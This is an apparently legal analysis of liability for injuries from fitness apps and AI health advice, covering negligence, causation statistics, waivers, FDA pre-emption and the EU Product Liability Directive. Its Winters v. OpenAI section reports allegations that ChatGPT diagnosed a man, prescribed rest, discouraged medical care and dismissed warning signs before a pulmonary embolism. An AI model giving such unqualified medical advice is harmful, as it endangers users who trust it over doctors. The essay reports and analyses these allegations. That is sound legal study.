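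For the woman on a beta blocker, the result depends on why she takes it. Suppose she has no symptoms and has run three times a week for several months. If she has heart disease, she needs recent medical clearance, because 70% of heart-rate reserve counts as vigorous exercise. If she takes the drug only for high blood pressure, the method doesn't require her to see a doctor, because it classifies high blood pressure as a risk factor, not as cardiovascular disease. An app could therefore follow this method correctly without ever detecting that its heart-rate formula was wrong for her.

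The Physical Activity Readiness Questionnaire for Everyone (PAR-Q+), which people can complete without a professional, would reveal that she takes the drug. Its seven opening questions ask about heart conditions and high blood pressure, chest pain, dizziness, other chronic illness, prescribed medication, bone or joint problems, and advice to exercise only under medical supervision. She would answer yes to the questions about blood pressure and medication.

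Those answers lead to further questions, including whether her condition is hard to control and whether her resting blood pressure is 160/90 or higher. If she answered no to these, the form would clear her to become more active but advise her to consult a qualified exercise professional about her plan. Nothing on the form would show that her target was impossible. Neither the PAR-Q+ nor the ACSM method replaces using the answer when setting the plan. The ACSM's exercise guidance separately recommends using ratings of effort for people whose drugs alter their heart rate.

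Both documents are good evidence of what a careful trainer does, but a court would not have to follow them. The ACSM wrote mainly for exercise professionals, not app developers. The company could also argue that long questionnaires discourage people from exercising, and that inactivity has its own risks. But answering seven questions takes only a minute or two, and answering one about heart or blood-pressure drugs takes seconds.

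### Limits, warnings and reported pain

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Learned Hand also wrote that a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts seldom apply this test with numbers, but it helps to separate the two faults in the woman's plan.

Asking about medication is such a small burden that even a modest risk would justify it. The case for limiting the long run is less clear. The earlier rough figures imply 1.6 extra injuries per 1,000 runs with a jump like hers. If each injury cost $5,000 in treatment and lost earnings, the expected cost would be $8 per run (0.0016 × $5,000). If the app raised her longest run by no more than 10% at a time, she would need four weekly steps to reach 11 km instead of one, which would add three weeks to her preparation. Runners would differ on whether avoiding an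 expected cost of $8 is worth that delay. The calculation assumes that the jump causes the extra injuries and that the three added runs carry no extra risk.

| Precaution | Evidence that a careful company would take it | Likely effect in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about heart and blood-pressure drugs | Strong, because the PAR-Q+ already asks about medication | Reveals the beta blocker |
| Use perceived effort for people on those drugs | Strong, because the ACSM recommends it | Removes the impossible target |
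| Limit or flag a large jump in the long run | Moderate, because many ordinary schedules contain such jumps | Might prevent the fracture |
| Stop increasing the load after reports of bone pain | Good, though no standard sets the details for apps | Helps only if she reports pain in time |

A warning might replace some of these measures, but only if it gives the user information she can act on. She wouldn't learn from "Consult your doctor before exercising" that the number on her watch may be wrong. She would learn it from "If you take a beta blocker, ignore this target and go by effort", which the company could show beside the target. Where the software can correct the fault, a court may also ask why the company warned users instead of fixing it. A warning makes more sense for the longer run, where the runner could choose between a faster and a gentler build-up.

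The app would receive more evidence once she began training. Her heart rate would level off at 130 in every hard run, however much she slowed or tired. A company that collects this data could program the app to flag a target that a user never reaches, as a trainer would. It is less reasonable to expect the app to detect a sore shin, but if she reports one, the app should change her next long run. Pain that is confined to one point on a bone and worsens with running may be a stress fracture, and a competent trainer would tell her to stop running and have it examined.

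*Rostai* again favours the company in California, because the trainer was not liable for misreading symptoms in front of him. But a company has a weaker excuse if its app ignores an explicit report of pain. The app doesn't have to interpret signs such as heavy breathing, and its designers had time to decide how it should respond to such a report.

### Winters v. OpenAI

The pending case that best tests these questions involves advice to rest. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations, which no court has yet tested.

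Winters had bowel and prostate problems and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model in June 2024. At first it gave general information and told him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that as he used it more, those reminders became rarer and the advice more personal. It suggested doses of supplements and later told him when to take prescription drugs.

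On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later another forced him to stop mid-sermon. Emergency staff examined him and thought he was stable. ChatGPT then allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan based on staying in his recliner. On 10 June he was so dizzy that he had to crawl to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between him and his chair, and it explained how to get back to the chair but did not tell him to seek urgent help.

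The plan also included a "Strong Recovery Circuit Level 1" of stretches and breathing exercises, and ChatGPT praised him when he finished it. This makes part of the advice a training prescription, though he does not allege that the exercises hurt him. He objects to the instruction to limit movement and the assurance that he didn't need a doctor. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that his condition would not be serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes.

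Winters had a massive pulmonary embolism on 13 July, with clots in both lungs, hours after ChatGPT allegedly described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". He survived after intensive care but needed rehabilitation, and he says he lost his career and home. His doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

The complaint gives two accounts of how the advice harmed him, and they support different claims about care. Both could be true. In one, weeks in the recliner caused the clots, which would make the plan itself dangerous. In the other, smaller clots may already have been causing his dizziness, and ChatGPT mistakenly explained the symptoms away. The main failure would then be not sending him to a doctor. OpenAI could point out that he was in the recliner partly because he was too dizzy to stand.

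### The claims and the relief sought

Winters makes eight claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. A fifth alleges negligence based on the unlicensed practice of medicine. The other three allege unfair business practices, invasion of privacy, and carelessness by Altman personally in taking over and rushing safety work before GPT-4o's release.

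The negligence claims against OpenAI hold it to the standard of a "reasonably prudent technology company". Tech Justice Law argues that such a company would have tested the model thoroughly, warned users clearly against replacing a doctor with it, and made it stop conversations in which it was giving dangerous medical advice. The complaint cites OpenAI's existing blocks on other requests, such as those for copyrighted song lyrics, as evidence that stopping a conversation was feasible. It also alleges that OpenAI knew more than 230 million people a week used ChatGPT for medical advice, yet gave them only a short notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes".

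These allegations make harm easy to foresee, but a workable standard of care needs more detail. A rule that stopped every conversation about health would also stop ChatGPT from telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A narrower duty to recognise serious symptoms and urge prompt medical care would be easier to defend. The complaint cites a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, a later OpenAI product, missed over half of the high-risk emergencies across 960 responses. That result supports concern about current users, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o in 2025.

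The licensing claim would hold OpenAI to a doctor's standard of care. Under California's evidence law, a court can presume that a defendant who broke a safety statute was careless, and the defendant then has to rebut that presumption. Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's lawyers, argues in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of malpractice. OpenAI could answer that a program isn't a person practising medicine, and that the lack of a licence did not cause the embolism. New York's highest court accepted a similar causation argument in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), about an unlicensed chiropractor, although the state's legislature later changed the rule.

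Part of the licensing claim also relies on a law that took effect almost six months after Winters's embolism. AB 489, the California law against AI systems that imply they have a health licence, came into force on 1 January 2026. The older ban on unlicensed medicine did apply in 2025, so the claim doesn't depend entirely on AB 489. The complaint has other flaws, such as a request for damages under statutes meant for cases where the victim has died, but his lawyers may be able to correct those by amendment.

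Winters wants compensation for his financial losses and suffering, as well as punitive damages. He also asks the court to order OpenAI to:

- end conversations automatically when a user needs immediate medical help
- refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, in a way that users can't circumvent
- destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it, and delete training data taken from its users
- warn users about dangerous medical advice and psychological dependence
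- pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe

Under an order to refuse treatment requests, ChatGPT could still write a half-marathon plan for a healthy runner, but probably not a programme for back pain. The restriction would prevent some injuries but also take useful advice away from people who can't easily see a physiotherapist.

### OpenAI's response and the related suits

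OpenAI has argued in related California suits that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That argument would not defeat Winters's negligence claims.

OpenAI's response to another suit over health advice suggests how it may defend this one. In May 2026, a family sued over a fatal overdose that they blame on ChatGPT's advice about drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that a spokesperson called the death heartbreaking and said that the conversations took place on a version no longer available, and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". Withdrawing that version protects future users but doesn't show whether the company took reasonable care when it offered it.

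No ruling on Winters's claims had been reported by early December 2026. The suits that California courts have grouped together may produce an early decision on duty. A February order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists five suits in that proceeding. By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News. Bernard and Hendrix report that they include many of the earlier suits brought by Tech Justice Law, which also represents Winters. Most of the publicised cases concern suicide or delusions, so a ruling in them might do little to clarify how carefully a chatbot must handle physical symptoms.

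No lawsuit over an injury from an AI-generated training plan had been reported by then either. *Flint v. Strava*, the best-known injury suit against a fitness app, concerned a cyclist who died chasing a leaderboard record, not one following a training plan. The lack of suits is weak evidence that the plans are safe, because a typical running injury would rarely justify the cost of hiring experts on both injuries and software.

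If Winters wins on negligence, the ruling would most help a runner who told a chatbot about chest pain or a sore shin and received another workout. Winters described his symptoms to ChatGPT for weeks, so his case is also about how the system used information the user gave it. The ruling would help the woman on a beta blocker less, because her case is about a question the app didn't include.

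## What must an injured user prove, and can waivers or assumed risk defeat the claim?

An injured user must prove both that her training plan was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. Runners get hurt on every kind of plan, so an injury alone doesn't show that the plan caused it. In an American civil case, she must show that the company's fault more likely than not caused the harm. The company may then argue that she accepted the risk, was partly to blame or agreed not to sue.

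### From group figures to one runner's fracture

An injured user can sometimes prove causation without statistics. If a treadmill throws a beginner off and she breaks her ankle, the cause is obvious. According to *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for federal judges, courts can often do without scientific studies when an injury closely follows its cause or has a well-understood mechanism. A stress fracture is harder to trace to a specific workout. Doctors know that repeated loading causes it, but it builds up over weeks, and any of the user's runs may have contributed.

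For injuries with an uncertain cause, some courts use a formula to turn a study's result into a probability for one person:

Probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

The relative risk is the injury rate among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people who were not. Suppose two groups of runners are the same size, and 10 are hurt in the group without a sudden jump in distance and 16 in the group with one. The relative risk is 1.6, and six of the 16 injuries are more than would be expected without the jump, so the chance that the jump caused any given one of the 16 is 37.5%. A relative risk of 2.3 gives about 57%. The probability exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2.

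The table applies the formula to the Garmin runner study.

| Increase over the longest recent run | Hazard ratio | Probability of causation | Range from the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 1.64 | 39% | 24% to 51% |
| 30–100% | 1.52 | 34% | 14% to 50% |
| More than 100% | 2.28 | 56% | 33% to 71% |

The woman on a beta blocker went from 8 km to 11 km, which puts her in the middle row. She would lose on these figures alone in a court that required a doubled risk.

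Many courts don't insist on a relative risk of 2. Green and colleagues describe considerable disagreement over whether it is a requirement or only a starting point, and cite a 2002 ruling in which a federal judge in New Jersey treated it as just one factor to weigh. A paper hosted by the National Academies notes that causation is normally a question for the jury and criticises courts that relied too heavily on scientific thresholds. The judges' manual now has a newer edition, Kagan, Kaye and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025). Its epidemiology chapter keeps much of the old one, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*.

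She can raise the probability that the jump caused her fracture by ruling out other causes. At a ratio of 1.52, there are 152 injuries after a jump for every 100 without one, so 52 are extra. If her doctors could exclude causes that account for more than 48 of the ordinary 100, such as a fall or an earlier fracture, the jump would become the more likely explanation. But she would need an expert who knows how often each cause produces fractures like hers. Green and colleagues point out that this method works only if a substantial share of the competing causes is known.

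The company could blame the fracture on the runner's low bone density. But American law generally does not excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually fragile, so the company would still be liable if its plan caused a fracture that a runner with stronger bones would have avoided.

### Where the formula goes wrong

A hazard ratio compares how quickly injuries occur, while a risk ratio compares the share of people hurt by a certain date. The two are practically the same for a single run, in which only a few people in 1,000 get hurt, but they differ over longer periods. If 35% of runners got hurt on a gentle plan over 18 months, a constant hazard ratio of 1.52 would mean that 48% got hurt on the harsher one. The risk ratio would be 1.37, and the formula would give 27% instead of 34%.

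Timing is another weakness in the woman's case. The study's ratios describe injuries per run, but her fracture appeared some weeks after the 11 km run. Her expert would have to explain why that run caused the fracture rather than a later one.

A group average can also hide large differences between people. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of about 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. If long runs worked like this, the average probability of causation of 34% would be wrong for every runner, because the actual probability would be 80% for a vulnerable runner and 9% for the others.

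The plan may also have brought forward a fracture she would have suffered later anyway. In that case, the formula understates the chance that the plan played a part. But her compensation would probably be smaller, because the company would have caused an earlier injury rather than an additional one.

In a negligence case, the court asks what would have happened if the company had taken proper care. If proper care meant limiting increases to 10%, the app would have scheduled 8.8 km, and the court must consider what she would have done with that schedule. The company might show that she often ran further than the app scheduled, or that she had been about to switch to a magazine plan with the same jump. If she had followed every session exactly, a jury could infer that she would have followed a gentler plan too. A study showing that app users get hurt no more often than other runners would not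 show whether proper care would have prevented her injury, because other plans may contain the same fault.

Her plan also had two faults, which may have worked together. Suppose the impossible heart-rate target made her run harder and raised her injury rate by 40%, an illustrative figure. If the two effects multiply, the combined ratio is 2.13 (1.52 × 1.4) and the probability is 53%. If they add, the ratio is 1.92 and the probability is 48%. No study has measured how they combine, so the experts would be arguing about an assumption that could decide the case.

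A strict 50% rule also produces odd results across many cases. If every jump had a ratio of 1.52, a company could cause a third of the injuries that followed its jumps and pay for none of them. At a ratio of 2.28, it might have to pay for all of them, including the 44% it didn't cause. Some judges and scholars would rather award each victim a share of her losses equal to the probability that the defendant caused her injury, but Green and colleagues found that courts had not adopted this approach in toxic-substance cases.

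### What the app's records can prove

A running app collects far more evidence about an injury than most defendants have. Its logs may show the session it scheduled, the distance the user ran, her heart rate and pace, and any pain she reported. If the app told her to run 11 km and she did, then reported a sore shin two days later, the records support her claim. If she ran 15 km instead, or had reported the pain before the run, they support the company.

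The records can also show what she saw. A company that relies on a warning should be able to show which version of the screen appeared on her phone and when. If the company keeps old versions of its sign-up form, it is easy to prove that the form didn't ask about medication.

With a template-based app, an engineer can enter the injured user's answers into the version she used and check whether it produces the same plan. This may not work with an LLM, because its answers vary. The parties would need the original conversation, the model version, the developer's hidden instructions and the settings. Experts could then generate a plan from her details 1,000 times. If 400 of the plans contained a similar jump, the fault would look systematic. If only one did, the company could argue that careful testing might well have missed it.

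Companies often replace models within months, so an injured user should ask the company early to keep the version she used. In federal court, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant data, and a judge can sanction it for failing to. She must also keep the data on her watch and phone. Scott Winters has asked a court to order OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it. If OpenAI destroyed the model before other plaintiffs had tested it, that could harm them.

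The company's records on other users may be her best evidence of causation. If half of its beginners had a cap on their long runs and half did not, comparing the two groups' injuries would be more relevant to her case than a study of Garmin owners. A later change to the plans is less useful because, under the federal rules of evidence, she can't use a safety improvement made after her injury to prove that the company was careless. She may use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company denies this.

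### Flint v. Strava and assumption of risk

Assumption of risk is the defence that the injured person accepted the dangers of an activity, either by agreement or by taking part. It defeated a claim against Strava by the family of William "Kim" Flint over his death in a cycling crash. Flint had held Strava's "King of the Mountain" title for the fastest recorded time on a descent in Tilden Park in Berkeley, California. In June 2010, after learning that someone had beaten his time, he rode down at least 10 mph above the 30 mph speed limit, according to BikeRadar's *Family sues Strava for cycling death*. BikeRadar reports that a car struck him, but The Verge Today's *Cycling app strava not to blame for kim flint death* says that he braked suddenly to avoid a car and his bike flipped.

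His parents sued Strava for negligence in June 2012. According to *One Year Old Lawsuit Against Strava Dismissed*, they alleged that the app encouraged dangerous behaviour and that Strava failed to warn cyclists that the road was unsuitable for racing. Strava denied this and countersued. Moss (2013), in *Strava wins lawsuit claim it was responsible for cyclist death*, could not find out what Strava claimed in the countersuit.

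In June 2013 Judge Marla Miller of the San Francisco Superior Court ruled for Strava without a trial. She held that Flint had "impliedly assumed the risks of bicycling" and that Strava had shown that cycling is inherently risky.

The decision does not bind other courts, and its facts differ in an important way from those of a training-plan case. Strava showed Flint a ranking, but he chose when, where and how fast to ride. The woman's app told her how far to run and displayed a target that prompted her to speed up. If Strava were sued over a plan from Runna, which it now owns, it could not argue that it had only recorded what people did.

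In California, assumed risk defeats a claim completely only when the injury came from a risk inherent in a sport, because a company has no duty to protect people from such risks. If the company did have a duty and the user knowingly took a chance, the court treats her choice as a form of shared fault and reduces her damages.

The company would argue, correctly, that stress fractures are an inherent risk of running. This is a strong defence to the claim about distance, because increasing distance is an ordinary part of training and she could see the 11 km on her calendar. It is a weaker defence to the heart-rate claim, because a target that the runner's heart can't reach is not an inherent part of running, and she could not knowingly accept a danger she had no reason to suspect. In California, the company would also cite *Rostai* to argue that even unsuitable instruction is part of training.

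The assumed-risk defence applies only to people who take part in the activity, so it does not cover a pedestrian hit by someone who is racing. Mionske (2012), in *Road Rights*, links Strava to a second death, that of Sutchi Hui, a pedestrian hit by a cyclist who was allegedly trying to beat his own best time.

### Ignoring pain and giving false answers

Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame and reduces the user's damages by her share. If the woman's losses were $20,000 and the jury found her 30% responsible, she would receive $14,000. At 60%, she would still receive $8,000 in California or New York, but nothing in most other states, which bar a claim when the plaintiff's share either reaches or exceeds 50%, depending on the state. Four states, including Virginia, generally bar a negligence claim if the plaintiff was at fault at all.

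The company's best argument would be that the injured runner kept running in pain. A runner who feels a sharp pain in one spot on her shin and completes three more hard sessions has probably made the injury worse. But if she reported the pain and the app scheduled the next long run anyway, much of the blame shifts back to the company. The jury would also have to separate the original fracture from the damage her later runs caused.

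False answers can hurt her claim even more. Suppose the app had asked whether she took heart medication and she had falsely said no. An honest answer would have removed the faulty target, so the company could argue that her answer was the real cause of her injury. Her claim is much stronger if the app never asked, because she had no reason to volunteer the information.

Fault is less clear when a runner exaggerates her mileage, because a company can predict that some users will overstate their fitness. A Runna user who falsely chose a higher ability level to unlock more mileage would bear some of the blame, but she could argue that the company should have compared her answer with the runs recorded on her watch.

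### Waivers and health disclaimers

A health disclaimer warns the user or limits what the company promises, while in a waiver the user gives up the right to sue. Companies often put both in their terms of use. Google describes its health coach as "Not a medical device", ChatGPT carries a notice that it "can make mistakes", and adidas tells users in its Running app terms to always consult their doctor. None of these statements by itself releases the company from liability for negligence. Strava goes further, and has long asked users in its terms to accept the risk of injury even where its own negligence contributes to it.

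California courts usually enforce waivers of ordinary negligence in sport, including gym waivers. They do not enforce waivers of gross negligence, which the Supreme Court of California's *Santa Barbara v. Super. Ct* (2007) defines as a "want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. In that case, Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy and cerebral palsy, drowned at a city summer camp for disabled children. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability for "any negligent act". About an hour before Katie drowned, the counsellor assigned to watch her saw her have a mild seizure. The counsellor later let her swim and looked away for no more than 15 seconds, and Katie disappeared.

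The court held that a waiver of liability for future gross negligence in recreation is generally unenforceable, because people should not be able to contract out of even a minimal standard of care. Katie's parents could therefore continue their case, though the court did not decide whether the city had been grossly negligent.

The difference between ordinary and gross negligence could decide an app user's case. Failing to ask about medication looks like ordinary negligence, which a clear waiver would probably cover. Continuing to increase a runner's distance after she repeatedly reported bone pain, or after internal data linked the plans to fractures, is much closer to gross negligence.

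The wording of a release also affects which injuries it covers. The court in *Hass*, the San Francisco half-marathon case, let a claim of gross negligence continue. Recreation Law concludes from the decision that non-lawyers must be able to understand a release and that the word "inherent" narrows the risks it covers. A release of the "inherent risks of running" might therefore cover an ordinary stress fracture but not an injury caused by a miscalculated heart-rate target.

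California voids some waivers of ordinary negligence as well. One ground is that the service is essential to the public, as in *Tunkl* (1963), where a hospital made a patient sign a release before admission. The court considered factors such as the patient's weak bargaining position and the lack of any option to pay more for protection. People can do without a running app, so this argument is unlikely to help its users. The argument is more plausible for a health chatbot that people consult because they can't see a doctor, particularly if the company encourages that use.

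A waiver also fails if it excuses a company from liability for breaking a public safety law. In *Whitehead v. City of Oakland*, a 2025 opinion published on FindLaw, the state supreme court refused to enforce a release against a cyclist who had hit a pothole on a charity training ride. It was the court's second such ruling in seven days, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court strikes another contractual damages limitation*. The opinion cites a 2006 case in which a man slipped on algae beside an L.A. Fitness pool. The gym's waiver blocked his ordinary negligence claim but not his claim that the gym had broken pool safety laws. An app user has no comparable law to cite, because no safety statute limits how quickly an exercise plan can increase her distance.

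She might avoid the waiver by suing over a defective product. In a 1993 case about ski bindings, a California appeals court held that a signed release did not bar a strict liability claim against the suppliers. If a court decides that her app is a product, she may be able to pursue a strict liability claim even if the waiver blocks her negligence claim.

### New York's statute on gyms

New York voids negligence waivers between the operator of a pool, gymnasium, "place of amusement or recreation, or similar establishment" and a customer who pays to use it. The law was meant to cover releases that customers may not notice or understand, such as one printed in a gym's membership form.

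John Evans was hurt doing squats under a personal trainer at a fitness centre in 2002, and alleged that the trainer had made him lift too much weight. In *Evans v Pikeway, Inc* (2004), the Supreme Court, Nassau County, held that the statute didn't apply because Evans was there for instruction, not recreation, and enforced his waiver. An appeals court later took a different approach in a case about a spa. Athletic Business' *Recreational facilities purpose can undermine the validity of some waivers* explains that the court looked at the facility's main purpose, so the statute can protect someone injured during a lesson at a recreational facility.

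Neither approach helps someone much if they are injured while following an app on public roads. In 2008, the New York Courts upheld a marathon runner's waiver because he had paid to enter the race, not to use the road. New York Appellate Digest (2014) reports that the same reasoning defeated the claim of a woman who fell from a rented Segway on a public trail. An app subscription pays for software, so the statute probably does not apply. A gym that includes an app in its membership would have more trouble enforcing its waiver.

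New Yorkers therefore have less protection from an app's waiver than from a gym's, even if both prescribe the same exercises. The app's waiver must still state unmistakably that it covers the company's own negligence, and it can't excuse gross negligence, according to Counsel Stack's *Schwartz v. Martin*. Merely telling users to see a doctor would not meet the first requirement.

### Arbitration clauses

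Many consumer apps have arbitration clauses in their terms, which require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce these clauses. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), companies have also been able to use them to prevent class actions.

A user bound by an arbitration clause can still win compensation from a careless company for an injury such as a fracture. But the user usually gets less access to the company's documents and has very little chance of appealing. An arbitrator's decision also creates no precedent and often stays private. If most disputes about training plans went to arbitration, courts might take many years to decide whether a plan is a product or what care its maker owes.

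The company must first show that she agreed to the clause. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused to send a customer of a fitness-class subscription service to arbitration because the service's sign-up screens did not make clear enough that clicking a button meant accepting the terms. A user can make the same argument against a waiver that appears only behind a link. A tick box beside a plain statement of the terms is much harder to challenge. Some clauses also let new users opt out within a short period, often 30 days, but that period has usually passed by the time a training injury appears.

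### Does FDA approval block a lawsuit?

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the negligence and product liability rules that an injured user relies on. The federal device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to federal ones. How far this protects a company depends on how closely FDA examined its product.

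In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after a wire in her pacemaker failed. FDA had cleared the device as substantially equivalent to an older one. The Supreme Court allowed her claims because that clearance tested equivalence, not whether the design was safe. It noted that FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours for full premarket approval.

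*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that ruptured in Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had given the catheter full approval, and the manufacturer could not change the design in ways that affected safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the federal statute barred his claims, because a jury verdict that the design was unsafe would in effect impose a requirement different from the FDA's. Patients can still sue if a company breaks the federal requirements and state law provides a remedy for the same failure.

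An injured user could usually sue over an arthritis app that FDA cleared as equivalent to an existing product, just as Lohr could sue over her pacemaker. The company might have a defence if FDA had set a specific rule on the point in dispute, such as the exact wording of a warning.

A wellness app has no such protection. If it isn't a device, the device statute does not apply, and FDA has set no requirements for its plans that a state claim could contradict. FDA's decision to leave low-risk products alone does not protect the company either. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a man sue over his wife's death from a boat propeller, although the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. To get the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*, an app company would need full premarket approval for its product.

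## How does European and British liability law treat software that gives advice?

European Union law will soon treat software as a product and stop companies from using their terms to avoid liability for defective software. The law does not settle whether a plan generated by an app counts as part of how the software works or only as information, which is not a product. Strict liability is narrower in Britain, where an app on its own probably isn't a product, but companies there cannot make consumers give up claims for injuries caused by negligence.

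### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Both impose strict liability and require an injured person to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The 1985 law defined a product as "all movables", which left the status of software in doubt. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability Directive*, concluded that the 1985 law did not cover standalone software.

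The new definition expressly includes software. According to a recital, software counts whether it is on the user's phone or on the company's servers, so a running app sold by subscription qualifies. A free app also qualifies if a company supplies it commercially. The Directive exempts open-source software shared outside any business, but a company that builds an open-source LLM into its running app is liable for the LLM's defects.

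If a running app used another company's commercial LLM, and a defect in the LLM made the app defective, an injured user could claim the full amount from either company. If the maker were outside the EU, she could also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, though a downloaded app may have neither. An app store would be liable only if consumers would believe that the store itself provided the app, and the store failed to identify a responsible company within a month of her request.

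The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier ones. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product in the EU, so the maker of an app launched in 2024 could argue that the old rules cover a user who joins in 2027. The user could reply that EU product law normally applies this test to each individual item rather than to the model, but that is hard to do for a program running on a server.

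A major update could bring an older app under the new rules, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Unless product safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. Replacing coach-written templates with an LLM might meet this test.

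### Which countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs by 17 August. Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills.

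Injured users could be worse off in a country that implements the Directive late, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. They would have to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ on some points. The Directive leaves compensation for pain and suffering to each country, and Freeman and colleagues note that Germany's bill allows it under the country's general civil law. Most of the laws and bills they describe also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not. This defence would not help the maker of the half-marathon app, because doctors have long known that beta blockers slow the heart.

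### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. The woman on a beta blocker therefore has a good argument that her unreachable target made the app defective. The jump in distance is again harder to call a defect.

A recital states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a general instruction to see a doctor would not protect the company. A specific warning about beta blockers might have more effect, because courts also consider how a company presents its product.

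Thorough testing could defeat a negligence claim over a rare dangerous plan from an LLM, but it is not a defence under the Directive. According to another recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The company also cannot avoid liability by showing that the fault appeared after the app's release if software or updates under its control caused the fault.

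A later improvement doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. For example, the caps and gentler plans that Runna introduced in 2026 would not by themselves win a case for a runner injured before the change.

### Evidence and presumptions

In many European countries, claimants have less access to a company's documents than in an American lawsuit. Under the Directive, a person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the rule that prescribed a runner's long run. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company can also request evidence from the runner, including the data on her watch.

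The Directive also requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the half-marathon plan |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose evidence as required | A defect | It withholds the sign-up form she used |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Possible if the EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers apps |
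| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in normal use | A defect | Unlikely, though it might apply if the app had scheduled 110 km instead of 11 |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link | A stress fracture is typical of training that increases too fast |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever she has shown to be likely | Most useful if an LLM wrote the plan |

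The fourth presumption could help her considerably. On the Garmin figures, the chance that the jump in distance caused her fracture was only about 34%. But under the Directive, the test is whether the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect", and a stress fracture is clearly consistent with a plan that overloads bone. However, the recital that explains this rule refers to harm "typically caused" by the defect. The company could argue that most fractures after such a jump would have happened anyway, and could also use the 34% figure to rebut the presumption.

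The last presumption would help less with the jump in distance, because she must show that causation is likely, and 34% is hard to describe as likely. It could help a runner whose app more than doubled her longest run, since the estimate for her was 56%. Courts that demand near certainty would often find that too low, but it could be enough under the presumption if the court accepted that proof was excessively difficult. The Directive gives machine learning as an example of complexity that can make proof this difficult, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI works.

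### Injuries, fault and waivers

A successful claimant can recover losses from a physical injury, such as medical bills and lost wages. The Directive also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. An eating disorder caused by an app's diet plan could qualify, but disappointment at missing a race would not.

An injured user normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. A separate limit usually ends her right to compensation ten years after the product reached the market.

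A company cannot exclude or limit its liability under the Directive by contract, and national law cannot cap it either. A waiver like Strava's would not block a claim. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A runner who ignored a sharp pain in her shin for three weeks might lose part of her award.

### The horseradish case

On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung printed a column by an expert in herbal medicine that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and removed it only when a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *An article in a printed newspaper that provides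 inaccurate health advice* (2021).

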